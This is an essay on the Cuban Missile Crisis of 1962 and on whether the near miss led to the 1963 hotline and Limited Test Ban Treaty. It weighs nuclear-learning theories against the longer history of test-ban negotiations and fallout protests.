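# The Cuban Missile Crisis and whether near misses can produce restraint

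## What happened in October 1962 and in the year that followed

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles the Soviets had secretly shipped to Cuba. By the usual count it lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw them. The State Department's Office of the Historian, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, describes it as the moment when the two superpowers came closest to nuclear conflict. Neither side fired a nuclear weapon, which makes the crisis a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, whether through skill, luck or both. Within a year the two governments had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most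 nuclear tests.

### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

Cuba became a Soviet ally after Fidel Castro took power at the start of 1959. In April 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Castro, but the landing failed. That November the United States began Operation Mongoose, a covert programme of sabotage and assassination plots. In the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) gave the threat of another attack as his only reason for arming the island.

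Historians think Khrushchev had other motives. In a survey of the literature, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Morgan (2023) ranks the defence of Cuba and the imbalance in long-range missiles together as the chief motives. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and some of those were not ready to fire. It had more than 500 shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. By moving some of them to Cuba, Khrushchev could double or triple the number of warheads able to reach the United States, years before his engineers could build enough intercontinental missiles to do the same.

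Khrushchev also had two lesser motives. He needed a success, because his farm reforms had collapsed and he had failed to intimidate Kennedy over Berlin. He also resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union, and wanted the Americans to know how it felt to have enemy missiles nearby. Few historians now believe that he planned to trade the missiles in Cuba for West Berlin, as Kennedy's advisers at first suspected. He never raised Berlin during the crisis.

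The defence of Cuba does not explain very well why Khrushchev sent missiles that could reach American cities. Several aides and Cuban officials urged him to announce a defence pact and send conventional arms openly, and Morgan thinks that more than 40,000 Soviet troops might have deterred an invasion without the missiles. Still, the fear of invasion was reasonable. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said at a 1989 conference in Moscow that he might have expected an invasion if he had been a Cuban leader, as Blanton recounts in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*.

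The plan was Khrushchev's own. He did not ask his intelligence analysts how Washington would react, and he went ahead even though his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned him of a political explosion in the United States. The Soviet leadership approved the idea in May 1962, although one member, Anastas Mikoyan, openly opposed it. The final plan provided for 36 medium-range missiles, with a range of about 1,770 kilometres, and 24 intermediate-range missiles that could fly more than twice as far. The medium-range missiles began to arrive in the holds of cargo ships on 9 September, but the intermediate-range missiles never reached Cuba.

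### How the Americans found them

Kennedy had publicly warned on 4 September against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, and Soviet officials had repeatedly denied any intention of doing so. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the middle of the island twice a month, but on 10 September a small group of senior officials under McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, stopped those flights. A U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory, China had shot down another, and the group feared a third incident. For five weeks the planes flew only around the edges of Cuba and found nothing, while Soviet crews built the launch sites. Morgan argues that the delay left Kennedy less time for diplomacy, since an earlier flight might have caught the work as it began.

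Reconnaissance flights directly over Cuba resumed on 14 October. The next day, analysts in Washington studying the photographs found medium-range missiles at San Cristóbal in western Cuba. Bundy told the president on the morning of the 16th.

### Air strike or blockade

Kennedy called together about fourteen advisers, a group that became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. They kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued. *A Chronology of Events* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998) lists the main options from the first meeting: a single strike on the missile sites, a wider attack on Cuban targets, a full campaign of bombing and invasion, or a naval blockade. Opinion at first leaned towards force, and Kennedy favoured an air strike.

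Supporters of a strike argued that the missiles would soon be ready. By 20 October intelligence analysts believed that crews could fire sixteen of them within eight hours of an order. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, pointed out that a blockade would do nothing about missiles already on the island. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to bomb the sites and other military targets.

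There were several arguments against an attack. McNamara reported on 17 October that the Joint Chiefs thought a small, "surgical" strike impractical, so any attack would have to expand into a large one and probably an invasion. An attack would kill Soviet soldiers, and the intelligence agencies warned that Moscow's response might escalate to general war. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, objected that a surprise attack would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse. On 21 October the president consulted General Walter Sweeney, whose aircraft would have done the bombing. Sweeney proposed several hundred sorties but could promise to destroy only about 90 per cent of the missiles, and the rest might still have been fit to launch.

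Kennedy chose the blockade, with an air strike or invasion in reserve if it failed. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally assumed a state of war, and the milder word helped him win the support of the Organization of American States.

The quarantine was also brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising the shared risk of war to make the other side give way. The warships could not remove missiles from Cuba, so any pressure they put on Khrushchev came from what Kennedy might do next.

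### From 22 to 28 October

Kennedy announced the discovery and the quarantine on television on the evening of Monday 22 October. He said the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. American forces in most of the world went on higher alert. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons began to fly around the clock, with a new one taking off whenever another landed. In a Gallup poll the next day, 84 per cent of Americans who knew of the situation supported the blockade, and about one in five expected it to lead to a third world war.

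The quarantine took effect on the morning of Wednesday 24 October. Khrushchev had already ordered Soviet ships back, and they were more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line when they turned, according to *Document Friday* (2010), on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted. Notes taken inside the Kremlin, which Blanton cites, also show that Khrushchev began to pull back almost as soon as Kennedy had spoken. The ExComm was in session, expecting a clash at sea, when it heard that some Soviet ships had stopped. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, remarked that the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and "the other fellow just blinked", and for decades the public wrongly believed that a standoff at the line had been the turning point. Khrushchev kept up his threats in public, and on the 24th he wrote to Kennedy that he would not tell Soviet captains to respect the quarantine.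 That day the American bomber and missile command went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, for the first time in its history.

Work on the launch sites continued, and by 25 October the CIA believed that some of the missiles were operational. On the evening of 26 October, Washington received a long, emotional letter from Khrushchev. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that tightened as each side pulled, and wrote that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, the need for Soviet military specialists there would disappear.

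Saturday 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, began with a second message from Khrushchev, this one broadcast over the radio. In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, he offered to take his missiles out of Cuba if the Americans took theirs out of Turkey. He had apparently read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposing that exchange, and decided he could get more than he had asked for the night before.

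While the ExComm debated which letter to answer, it learned that a U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace in the far north, and then that another had been lost over Cuba. A Soviet anti-aircraft crew had shot down the second plane, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on the U-2s, but the crew expected an invasion at any hour, and a deputy commander in Cuba gave permission while his superior was away. Four days earlier the ExComm had agreed to destroy any battery that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy now chose not to. Meanwhile, American warships were dropping signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, and neither Kennedy nor his advisers knew that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

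Most of the ExComm wanted to accept the first letter and ignore the second. Kennedy kept returning to the Turkish missiles. They were obsolete, and he doubted that he could justify a war over Cuba when a trade might have prevented it. His public reply, the *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba* (1962), took up the terms of the first letter and did not mention Turkey. He then sent his brother to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, with a private offer on the Turkish missiles and a request for an answer within a day.

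Kennedy also had a fallback if that failed. Through Rusk, he arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to be ready to ask the UN's acting secretary-general to propose the missile trade publicly. Kennedy could then have accepted it as a UN suggestion. Rusk disclosed this plan only in 1987.

It proved unnecessary, because Khrushchev accepted on the morning of Sunday 28 October. He was in a hurry because he had learned that his officers had shot down a plane against his orders, and that Castro was urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Moscow broadcast the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*, in which he announced an order to dismantle the weapons, crate them and return them to the Soviet Union.

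### The settlement, public and secret

Under the settlement, the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances that it would not invade the island. Kennedy also promised to remove the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but only on condition that the promise stay secret.

Khrushchev carried out his part of the agreement quickly, though the quarantine lasted until 20 November because Kennedy also demanded the removal of Soviet IL-28 bombers. Kennedy had made his pledge not to invade Cuba conditional on United Nations supervision there, and Castro, furious at a bargain made without consulting him, refused to admit inspectors. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee*, Rusk told the ExComm that a formal statement with all the necessary conditions would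 sound like a threat to invade. On 21 November, in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy wrote only that there need be no fear of an invasion while matters kept to their "present favorable course". The two governments never put the pledge into a binding document, but the United States has not invaded Cuba since the crisis.

Robert Kennedy made the secret promise at a meeting with Dobrynin, and the two surviving records of that meeting conflict. In the *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Dobrynin reported that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey, but needed four or five months to remove the missiles and could say nothing in public because an open deal would tear NATO apart. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, Robert Kennedy (1962) wrote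 that he had ruled out any "quid pro quo". His typescript included a sentence about settling the matter in four or five months, but someone crossed it out by hand.

Dobrynin's version is more believable. Robert Kennedy dated his memorandum 30 October, the same day he returned a private letter in which Khrushchev had tried to confirm the Turkish bargain in writing. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he told Dobrynin that such a document could ruin his political career if it became public. The Americans also kept to the timetable Dobrynin had reported. The Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in Turkey, and thirty more in Italy, in April 1963.

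Only nine American officials knew of the promise, according to Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023). Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. Rusk and McNamara told Congress that there had been no deal. President Kennedy misled three former presidents about it by telephone. He also helped two friendly journalists with an article that mocked Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, for proposing the trade that Kennedy himself had made. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, cut the passages that described the bargain.

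The secret held for about twenty-six years. Bundy revealed it in a book in 1988, Dobrynin and Sorensen confirmed it at the Moscow conference in January 1989, and Dobrynin's cable became public in 1994. For a generation, people who drew lessons from the crisis relied on a false account in which Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev simply backed down.

### The next year, and the question it raises

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington that called for a new approach to the Soviet Union. On 20 June the two governments signed an agreement in Geneva to set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space but allows them underground. The treaty came into force on 10 October.

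Steps like these are examples of restraint, meaning a limit that a state voluntarily puts on its own weapons or conduct, alone or by agreement. The hotline and the test ban were also arms control, a narrower term for agreements between rivals that limit weapons, tests or risky conduct without ending the rivalry. The rivalry continued in 1963, and both countries kept building missiles.

The order of events suggests that the scare caused the restraint but doesn't prove it, because diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban for years before anyone photographed a missile in Cuba. Governments often tighten rules after a disaster, when everyone can see the damage. It is less clear whether a near miss can have the same effect, since it leaves no such damage and people can disagree about how near it was.

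One view is that the crisis did produce restraint. Allison (2022) argues in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that coming close to war taught Kennedy that nuclear rivals must constrain themselves and each other, and that this lesson led to the hotline and later arms control. A second view is that older pressures produced the agreements, and that the crisis at most sped up a deal on nuclear testing that was already within reach. A third view is that a narrow escape tends to make people confident, because they take their survival as proof that they had the danger under control.

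## The view that fear taught both leaders restraint

Some scholars hold that Kennedy and Khrushchev became more careful after October 1962 because the crisis had frightened them. Political scientists call this nuclear learning, meaning that experience lastingly changes leaders' beliefs about nuclear danger. There is good evidence that fear helped end the crisis by making both men look for a way out. Its effect the following year, when no attack was imminent, is more relevant to the hotline and the test ban but much harder to prove.

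### Blight and Nye

Some theorists of war have argued that leaders who blundered into past wars would have held back if a crystal ball had shown them the results, and that nuclear weapons seem to provide one, since everybody knows roughly what a nuclear war would do. The psychologist James Blight builds on this idea in *The Shattered Crystal Ball* (1992). He argues that in October 1962 the leaders knew what a nuclear war would be like but could no longer tell whether their own next order would start one, and that fear made them step back. McNamara, who had sat through the ExComm meetings, endorsed the book and wrote that he remembered the fear well.

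Blight was arguing against the more comfortable view that Kennedy's nerve and judgement had produced the peaceful outcome, which he says in *James Blight on the Cuban Missile Crisis* many former officials and scholars held for about twenty-five years. Between 1987 and 1992, a series of conferences brought together American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the crisis, along with newly declassified documents. Researchers kept finding gaps between what the leaders thought they controlled and what was happening in and around Cuba. Glaeser (2025), a sociologist, similarly argues that moving military units from peacetime routines to crisis deployment quickly gave both leaders serious command problems.

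Much of this came out only decades later, and Kennedy and Khrushchev could fear only what they knew at the time. But by 28 October each knew of at least one dangerous act by his own forces that he had not ordered, which is probably enough for Blight's argument. Kennedy knew about the stray U-2, and Khrushchev knew that his forces had shot down Major Anderson's plane.

Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, distinguished two kinds of learning by governments in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). In simple learning, leaders find better means to the same ends, while in complex learning they change the ends themselves or the priority they give them. He drew on the work of the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön on single-loop and double-loop learning.

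The hotline looks like simple learning. According to Allison, messages between the leaders took eleven hours to arrive during the crisis. A faster link would help them manage the next crisis without changing what they wanted from each other. If Khrushchev stopped trying to push the Western powers out of Berlin because he had decided no gain there was worth the risk, that would be complex learning. It would also be better evidence that fear had taught him something, since a government can install a hotline without being afraid.

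In a later article, *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), Nye wrote that large organisations often learn in jumps, because a crisis gives people one dramatic event around which to organise many separate experiences. He thought the missile crisis had done this, and that both leaders drew lessons about cooperation from coming so close to war. But he thought governments also learn in other ways. Repeated dealings can show rivals that cooperation benefits them, and informal meetings such as the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs talked about arms control, reinforced what governments were learning. The two sides had also separately reached similar conclusions about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, before the crisis.

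### Cohen's theory

Michael Cohen, another political scientist, has worked out the argument about fear in the most detail. His theory concerns leaders who have recently acquired nuclear weapons and want to change the existing order, as Khrushchev did in Berlin. It first explains why these leaders take risks. In his 2012 doctoral thesis, *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force*, Cohen blames three mistakes in reasoning. The leaders assume that weapons with enormous destructive power must bring enormous bargaining power. When an opponent gives way after a threat, they credit the threat, even if the opponent had other reasons. And because they recall their own threats more easily than anything else that was happening, they overestimate how often threats will work.

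Khrushchev may have made these mistakes after the Suez crisis of 1956. During the crisis, he hinted at missile attacks on Britain and France, which had invaded Egypt. Both withdrew, mainly because of American pressure. Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, calls the threat a bluff and quotes Khrushchev's son Sergei, who said his father had learned that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect". According to Cohen, the Soviet Union could not reliably hit the United States with such missiles until 1959.

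Nuclear threats meant to force a change usually fail. Cohen (2013), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?*, cites a study of threats made between 1918 and 2001 in which such nuclear threats succeeded about a fifth of the time. When the opponent resists, the leader who made the threat keeps pushing until he causes a crisis serious enough to frighten him.

Cohen defines fear narrowly, as a leader's expectation of nuclear destruction within hours or days. Knowing what nuclear weapons do, or having read about other people's crises, is not enough. For fear to teach restraint, the leader must also believe he has some control over whether war breaks out. Cohen predicts that such a leader will become more pessimistic about threats getting out of hand, make fewer of them, and take fewer risks even in unrelated parts of his foreign policy. A leader who is just as frightened but thinks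 he can't prevent the war may use his weapons while he still has them.

The point about control comes from experiments by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner and their colleagues. In the work Cohen describes, people frightened with pictures of snakes or of the September 11 attacks then took fewer risks than people who had not seen the pictures. The effect was strongest in people who thought they had moderate control over what they feared, and weaker in those who felt they had either no control or complete control.

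Research ethics require such fear to wear off within minutes or hours, so these experiments cannot show that a fright changes anyone's behaviour for years. Cohen argues that expecting a nuclear war should affect a leader far more than a picture affects a volunteer. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and his theory depends on it.

Castro's behaviour in October 1962 fits the point about control. According to Blight, the Cubans had thought an American invasion virtually inevitable since the Bay of Pigs and felt they had nothing to lose. They shot at low-flying American planes and urged the Soviet troops on the island to strike first. Kennedy and Khrushchev grew more cautious during the same days, and each could still end the crisis by giving something up. This suggests that Blight's argument has a limit, because the feeling that control is slipping makes leaders careful only while they think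 they have some left.

Cohen divides Khrushchev's career into the periods before and after the missile crisis. Between 1958 and 1962 Khrushchev made three threats over West Berlin, persisting after the tactic failed in 1959 and again in 1961. Cohen searched Soviet archival material and the literature on Khrushchev, and found no evidence that he feared imminent nuclear war before 24 October 1962. The 2015 article dates his fear from slightly earlier, after Kennedy's television address on the 22nd. The difference matters because Khrushchev had already turned his ships round by the 24th, and if he was not yet afraid when he gave that order, something other than fear had made him careful.

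Cohen writes that after the crisis Khrushchev did not try to put missiles back into Cuba, accepted the situation in West Berlin, and made concessions in the test ban talks. He also reacted passively to events in Iraq and Laos that he might once have contested.

Kennedy fits the theory less neatly. The United States had owned nuclear weapons since 1945 and was defending the existing order in Berlin, so he had no comparable campaign of threats to give up. Cohen's 2017 book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, gives long chapters to the Soviet Union and Pakistan and covers Kennedy in a chapter of shorter cases.

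*When Proliferation Causes Peace* compares the fear theory with two others in which leaders learn by rational calculation, according to Kang's review of the book. A theory based on Kenneth Waltz's work predicts that new nuclear powers will be cautious from the start, because they can see what happened to others. A signalling theory predicts that a leader will make threats to show resolve and stop when the opponent shows that it is serious too. Khrushchev's behaviour fits neither theory, because he made threats early and kept making them after the West had stood firm.

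### The letters, the speech and Berlin

The two leaders' letters show fear during the crisis. In his 26 October letter with the image of the knot, Khrushchev also wrote that neither of them could stop a war once it began. He added that he had been through two wars and had seen them roll through towns and villages. On the 28th, in the message announcing the withdrawal, he complained about the U-2 that had strayed over Soviet territory. He wrote that it could easily have been mistaken for a nuclear bomber and pushed his side into a fateful step. Kennedy replied the same day that both of them had known events were approaching a point where they might become unmanageable.

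These passages are close to what Blight describes, because both men wrote about losing control as well as about a deliberate attack. But they were also bargaining. Khrushchev wanted a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba, so he had good reason to tell Kennedy that war was near.

Khrushchev's statements to his own side are better evidence. Cohen quotes him admitting to the Soviet leadership that "We started out and then got afraid", and worrying that an American attack and a Soviet response might turn into a big war. On 30 October he told the president of Czechoslovakia that they had been "truly on the verge of war". That December he said that of course he had been scared, and that he was glad of it if his fear had helped to avert a nuclear war. By then, however, he had to justify his retreat, and citing fear for the world made him look better than admitting weakness.

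On 30 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that some good had come of the evil, since people now had a clearer sense of what thermonuclear war threatened. He wanted the two governments to settle the disputes that could cause another crisis, and to stop nuclear tests. Kennedy had already written, in his reply of the 28th, that they should give priority to a test ban and to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons. So within days both men were connecting the danger they had escaped with arms control, although neither was proposing anything new.

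Kennedy made his fullest public statement on 10 June 1963, in his commencement address at American University. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace and the Soviet Union, and reminded them that the Soviets had lost at least twenty million people in the Second World War. He announced that American, Soviet and British negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He said nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that force an opponent to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war".

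Allison regards that last warning as Kennedy's main lesson from the crisis, and explains it by the odds of war. Kennedy had privately put the risk of nuclear war in October at between one in three and even. At one in three, two rivals that went through five such crises would have only about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them. A leader who believed this would try to prevent the next crisis instead of preparing to win it, which is complex learning in Nye's terms.

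The speech is good evidence of what Kennedy believed in 1963, but weaker evidence that the crisis taught it to him. He did not mention Cuba, and he had said similar things before. In September 1961 he told the United Nations that everyone lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, which accident, miscalculation or madness could bring down at any moment. The clearer change was in what he was prepared to do. In April 1962 he had resumed atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviets did, but in the speech he offered to hold off on such tests before there was any treaty.

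Soviet conduct over Berlin is probably the best test of the fear theory, since the missile crisis settled nothing there. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city", then let the deadline pass. He set another at a summit with Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. That August, East Germany closed the border and began to build the Wall. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), Khrushchev warned John McCloy, chairman of the Council on Foreign Relations, during the Berlin crises that he would answer one new division in Germany with two, and send 150 to 200 if necessary.

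Khrushchev issued no more ultimatums over Berlin after October 1962. He still asked Kennedy in letters for a German peace treaty and a new arrangement for the city, but set no deadline. Soviet soldiers held up American convoys on the road to West Berlin in October and November 1963 in a dispute over inspection procedures, but let them through within a few days each time.

Cohen's theory predicts this pattern, but fear is not the only possible cause. The Berlin Wall had solved the most urgent problem by stopping the flight of East Germans to the West, and in January 1963 Khrushchev told East German communists that a peace treaty mattered less now that they had the Wall. He had also just lost a very public contest, along with the missiles in Cuba that might have made a new threat more believable.

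The Wall does not explain the timing well, because in September 1962, a year after it went up, Khrushchev was still telling Kennedy that he would return to the Berlin question after the American elections in November. Cohen answers the point about lost missiles by arguing that the overall military balance hardly changed, and that nothing Kennedy did could have prevented another ultimatum. He also believes that Khrushchev had Berlin in mind when he sent the missiles. Historians dispute this, but Cohen's argument about what happened afterwards does not depend on it.

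### Objections and replies

Very few leaders have been through a nuclear crisis, and Kang doubts that anyone can generalise from them. Cohen replies that the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan had different cultures, leaders and grievances, yet each became more moderate after a crisis that frightened its leader. He also cites a statistical study by Michael Horowitz, who found that states get into fewer conflicts as they gain experience with nuclear weapons. This finding supports the idea that experience matters, but it does not show that fear was the reason.

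A larger sample might not solve the problem. No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war, so nobody can compare frightened leaders who stepped back with frightened leaders who did not. Khrushchev's record after the crisis is also short, because his colleagues removed him from power two years later, in October 1964.

Fear is also hard to measure separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If historians infer that Khrushchev was afraid from the fact that he backed down, they cannot then use his fear to explain why he did so. Cohen argues that if later scholars can see from the mobilisations and the diplomacy that war was close, the leaders who ordered them must have seen it too. This does not fully solve the problem, because people can be in great danger without being afraid. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin,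 and Cohen has to assume that this did not frighten Khrushchev enough to teach him restraint. Kang makes the related complaint that the book never explains how an opponent's actions produce fear.

Khrushchev's own words partly answer this objection, since they are evidence of fear that does not depend on what he did next. Cohen's claim that Khrushchev was not afraid before the crisis is weaker, because it rests on a lack of evidence in the archives, and a leader who was bluffing would be unlikely to tell his colleagues that he was scared.

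Other researchers accept that they must infer beliefs from conduct. Weil (2011), in *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate honours thesis, compares beliefs to quarks, which physicists detect only through their effects. He treats each year of Khrushchev's foreign policy from 1955 to 1963 as a separate case and weighs learning against rival explanations such as the nuclear balance, the quarrel with China and domestic politics. He concludes that the missile crisis did change Khrushchev's beliefs, but notes that Soviet negotiators were quite accommodating about nuclear tests during the Berlin crisis that began in 1958. If Khrushchev could make threats over one issue and compromise on another before the missile crisis frightened him, his compromises of 1963 do not by themselves show that his beliefs had changed.

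The restraint may also have been narrower than Cohen's theory predicts. *The Nuclear Seduction*, a study of Cold War dangers, argues that leaders of nuclear states knowingly continued to risk nuclear war through reckless actions in Third World conflicts. If the two governments avoided another crisis like Cuba but ran such risks elsewhere, they learned something less than the general caution Cohen expects from a frightened leader.

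A further objection is that Khrushchev was cautious about nuclear war long before 1962. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018) traces his views through Soviet archives. In the spring of 1954 he read an article by Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb project, predicting that massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the countries at war. Khrushchev telephoned for an explanation, and Kurchatov told him the article understated the effects. In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb. The scientists had reduced its power because they were afraid of doing too much damage, but it still destroyed almost everything within five kilometres. Three months later Khrushchev told a party congress that the two blocs' weapons made war "unthinkable, if not impossible".

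Craig and Radchenko conclude that Khrushchev, despite his bluster, was determined throughout to avoid a nuclear war. On their account, he stepped back in October 1962 because of a conviction he had held for years and did not need to learn restraint from the crisis.

Cohen has a good reply. Khrushchev knew all this in 1956 and still issued the Berlin ultimatum in 1958, so his horror of nuclear war was evidently not enough to keep him from making threats. Because that horror stayed the same throughout, it cannot explain why he later stopped. The two accounts can also be combined. A leader who is sure he will never start a nuclear war can bluff quite freely, as long as he is also sure he can stop in time. Khrushchev became less sure he could stop in time after his own officers fired a missile against his orders in October 1962.

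## The view that older pressures produced the test ban

There is a good case that the test ban would have happened without the missile crisis. People had protested against radioactive fallout since 1954, the nuclear powers had been negotiating since 1958, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both worried about which country would build a bomb next. By September 1962 the two leaders agreed that they should stop testing in the air, under water and in space, and were arguing mainly about underground tests. But the same pressures had failed to produce a treaty for years.

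### Fallout and the moratorium

At the end of February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosive force of 8 megatons, but it reached 15, about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after such an explosion, spread for hundreds of miles and fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom later died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a military analysis from that May, which found that the bomb had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life.

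Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, but its own studies raised doubts, especially about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into food. In 2001 American government researchers tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

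Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, helped turn public alarm into a campaign. In 1956 he helped persuade Adlai Stevenson, then running for president, to make ending nuclear tests one of his main issues. The next year he helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and wrote its first newspaper advertisement, which called on all countries to stop testing at once. Similar groups formed abroad. In *Looking Back*, Wittner considers this pressure a key reason the three powers stopped testing in 1958.

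As a historian of the disarmament movement, Wittner may be inclined to rate its influence highly, but records of private meetings in the Eisenhower administration support his view. In May 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked a group of advisers whether better weapons were worth the moral isolation of the United States.

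The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests. That August, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through some last tests in September and October, then began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva on 31 October. The moratorium that followed rested only on separate declarations by each government, yet it lasted nearly three years. It ended on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union began testing again. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers set off a record 178 explosions in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*.

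Governments had held back from testing for nearly three years without a near miss to frighten them. But fear of fallout was not enough to keep the moratorium going once the two sides were quarrelling over Berlin.

### Why underground tests needed inspections

A country can hardly hide a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Wind carries the radioactive debris far away, where aircraft can collect it, and distant instruments pick up the explosion's sound waves and radio pulse. American acoustic sensors detected the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost at once.

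A tremor may be the only sign of an underground test that outsiders can detect. Seismographs can record it hundreds or thousands of kilometres away, but they also record earthquakes. In principle the two can be told apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. Background noise can hide that movement when the tremor is weak, and seismologists around 1960 often could not tell whether they had recorded a test or an earthquake. Western governments therefore wanted on-site inspections, in which a foreign team would visit the place where a suspicious tremor began.

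At a conference in Geneva in the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs thought that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. A few months later, the US Air Force analysed a new series of American underground tests and concluded that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were much more common than the experts had assumed. Soviet negotiators were right to object, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Meanwhile, in July 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser relied on the bad figures when he told him that detecting small tests could mean inspecting about 1,715 tremors a year.

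Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, raised another problem. A country could muffle the tremor from a test by exploding the bomb inside a huge cavity. In theory, a 100-kiloton test might then look like a half-kiloton one. The idea stood up to scrutiny, but hiding even a 10-kiloton test would have required a hole of about a million cubic metres.

American negotiators wanted to inspect enough tremors to make cheating risky, and their usual rule was one inspection for every five tremors that nobody could identify. Suppose there are fifty such tremors in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose at random and always recognise a test, ten inspections give them about a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one. Seven inspections give them about a 55 per cent chance, and three about 28 per cent.

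The dispute over the number of inspections was therefore substantive, although the arithmetic overstates how well inspection would have worked. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that a visit had only a very small chance of finding proof of a secret test. But Khrushchev argued that year that the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect", in which case a few visits might be enough.

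Soviet officials called inspection a cover for spying, and they had some reason to. Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

### What was on offer before October 1962

The Western governments had proposed something close to the final treaty three times before the crisis. In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban without inspections. On 27 August 1962 they put forward two drafts, one banning all tests and the other banning only those in the air, under water and in space. The Soviet government rejected all of these offers. The narrower August 1962 draft nevertheless became the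 1963 treaty with only two changes, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

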